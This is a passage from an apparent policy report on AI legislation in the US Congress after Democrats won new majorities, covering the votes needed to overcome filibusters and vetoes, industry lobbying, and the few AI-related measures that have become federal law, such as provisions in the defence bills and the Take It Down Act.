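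Democrats still need Republican votes despite their new majorities. A bill that every Democrat supported would need at least 4 Republicans to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. The eight Republicans in the caucus would supply only about a quarter of those House votes, even if they all kept their seats and voted to override. Libertarians at the Cato Institute welcome this obstacle. The institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* predicts that the threat of a veto will rule out heavy regulation, and recommends narrow laws that also limit the president's power over AI companies.

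Democrats may not stay united either. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) warns that both parties have a history of giving way to the technology industry's money and access, and expects companies to court the new majority. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the proposed select committee to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule the committee out.

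### What has become federal law

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to test their models, accept outside audits or report loss of control. The FRONTIER Act had not left committee, and the chip restrictions still depended on the final text of the defence bill.

A few smaller measures have become law:

- The defence bill for fiscal year 2025 includes the commitment on AI and nuclear weapons for which Encode claims credit.
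- The defence bill for fiscal year 2026 told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The AI Policy Network campaigns for preparation of this kind, but a similar aim doesn't show that its lobbyists obtained the provision.
- The Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. It places no duties on frontier developers as such.

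Everything else at the federal level, including CAISI's testing and the White House accord of September, depends on the executive branch or the companies' consent. The president could revoke his executive order on state laws at any time.

The largest result so far is therefore that Congress did not override the states, so California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's will follow a year later. When the FRONTIER Act lapses in January, Trahan will have to reintroduce it in a House that her party controls.
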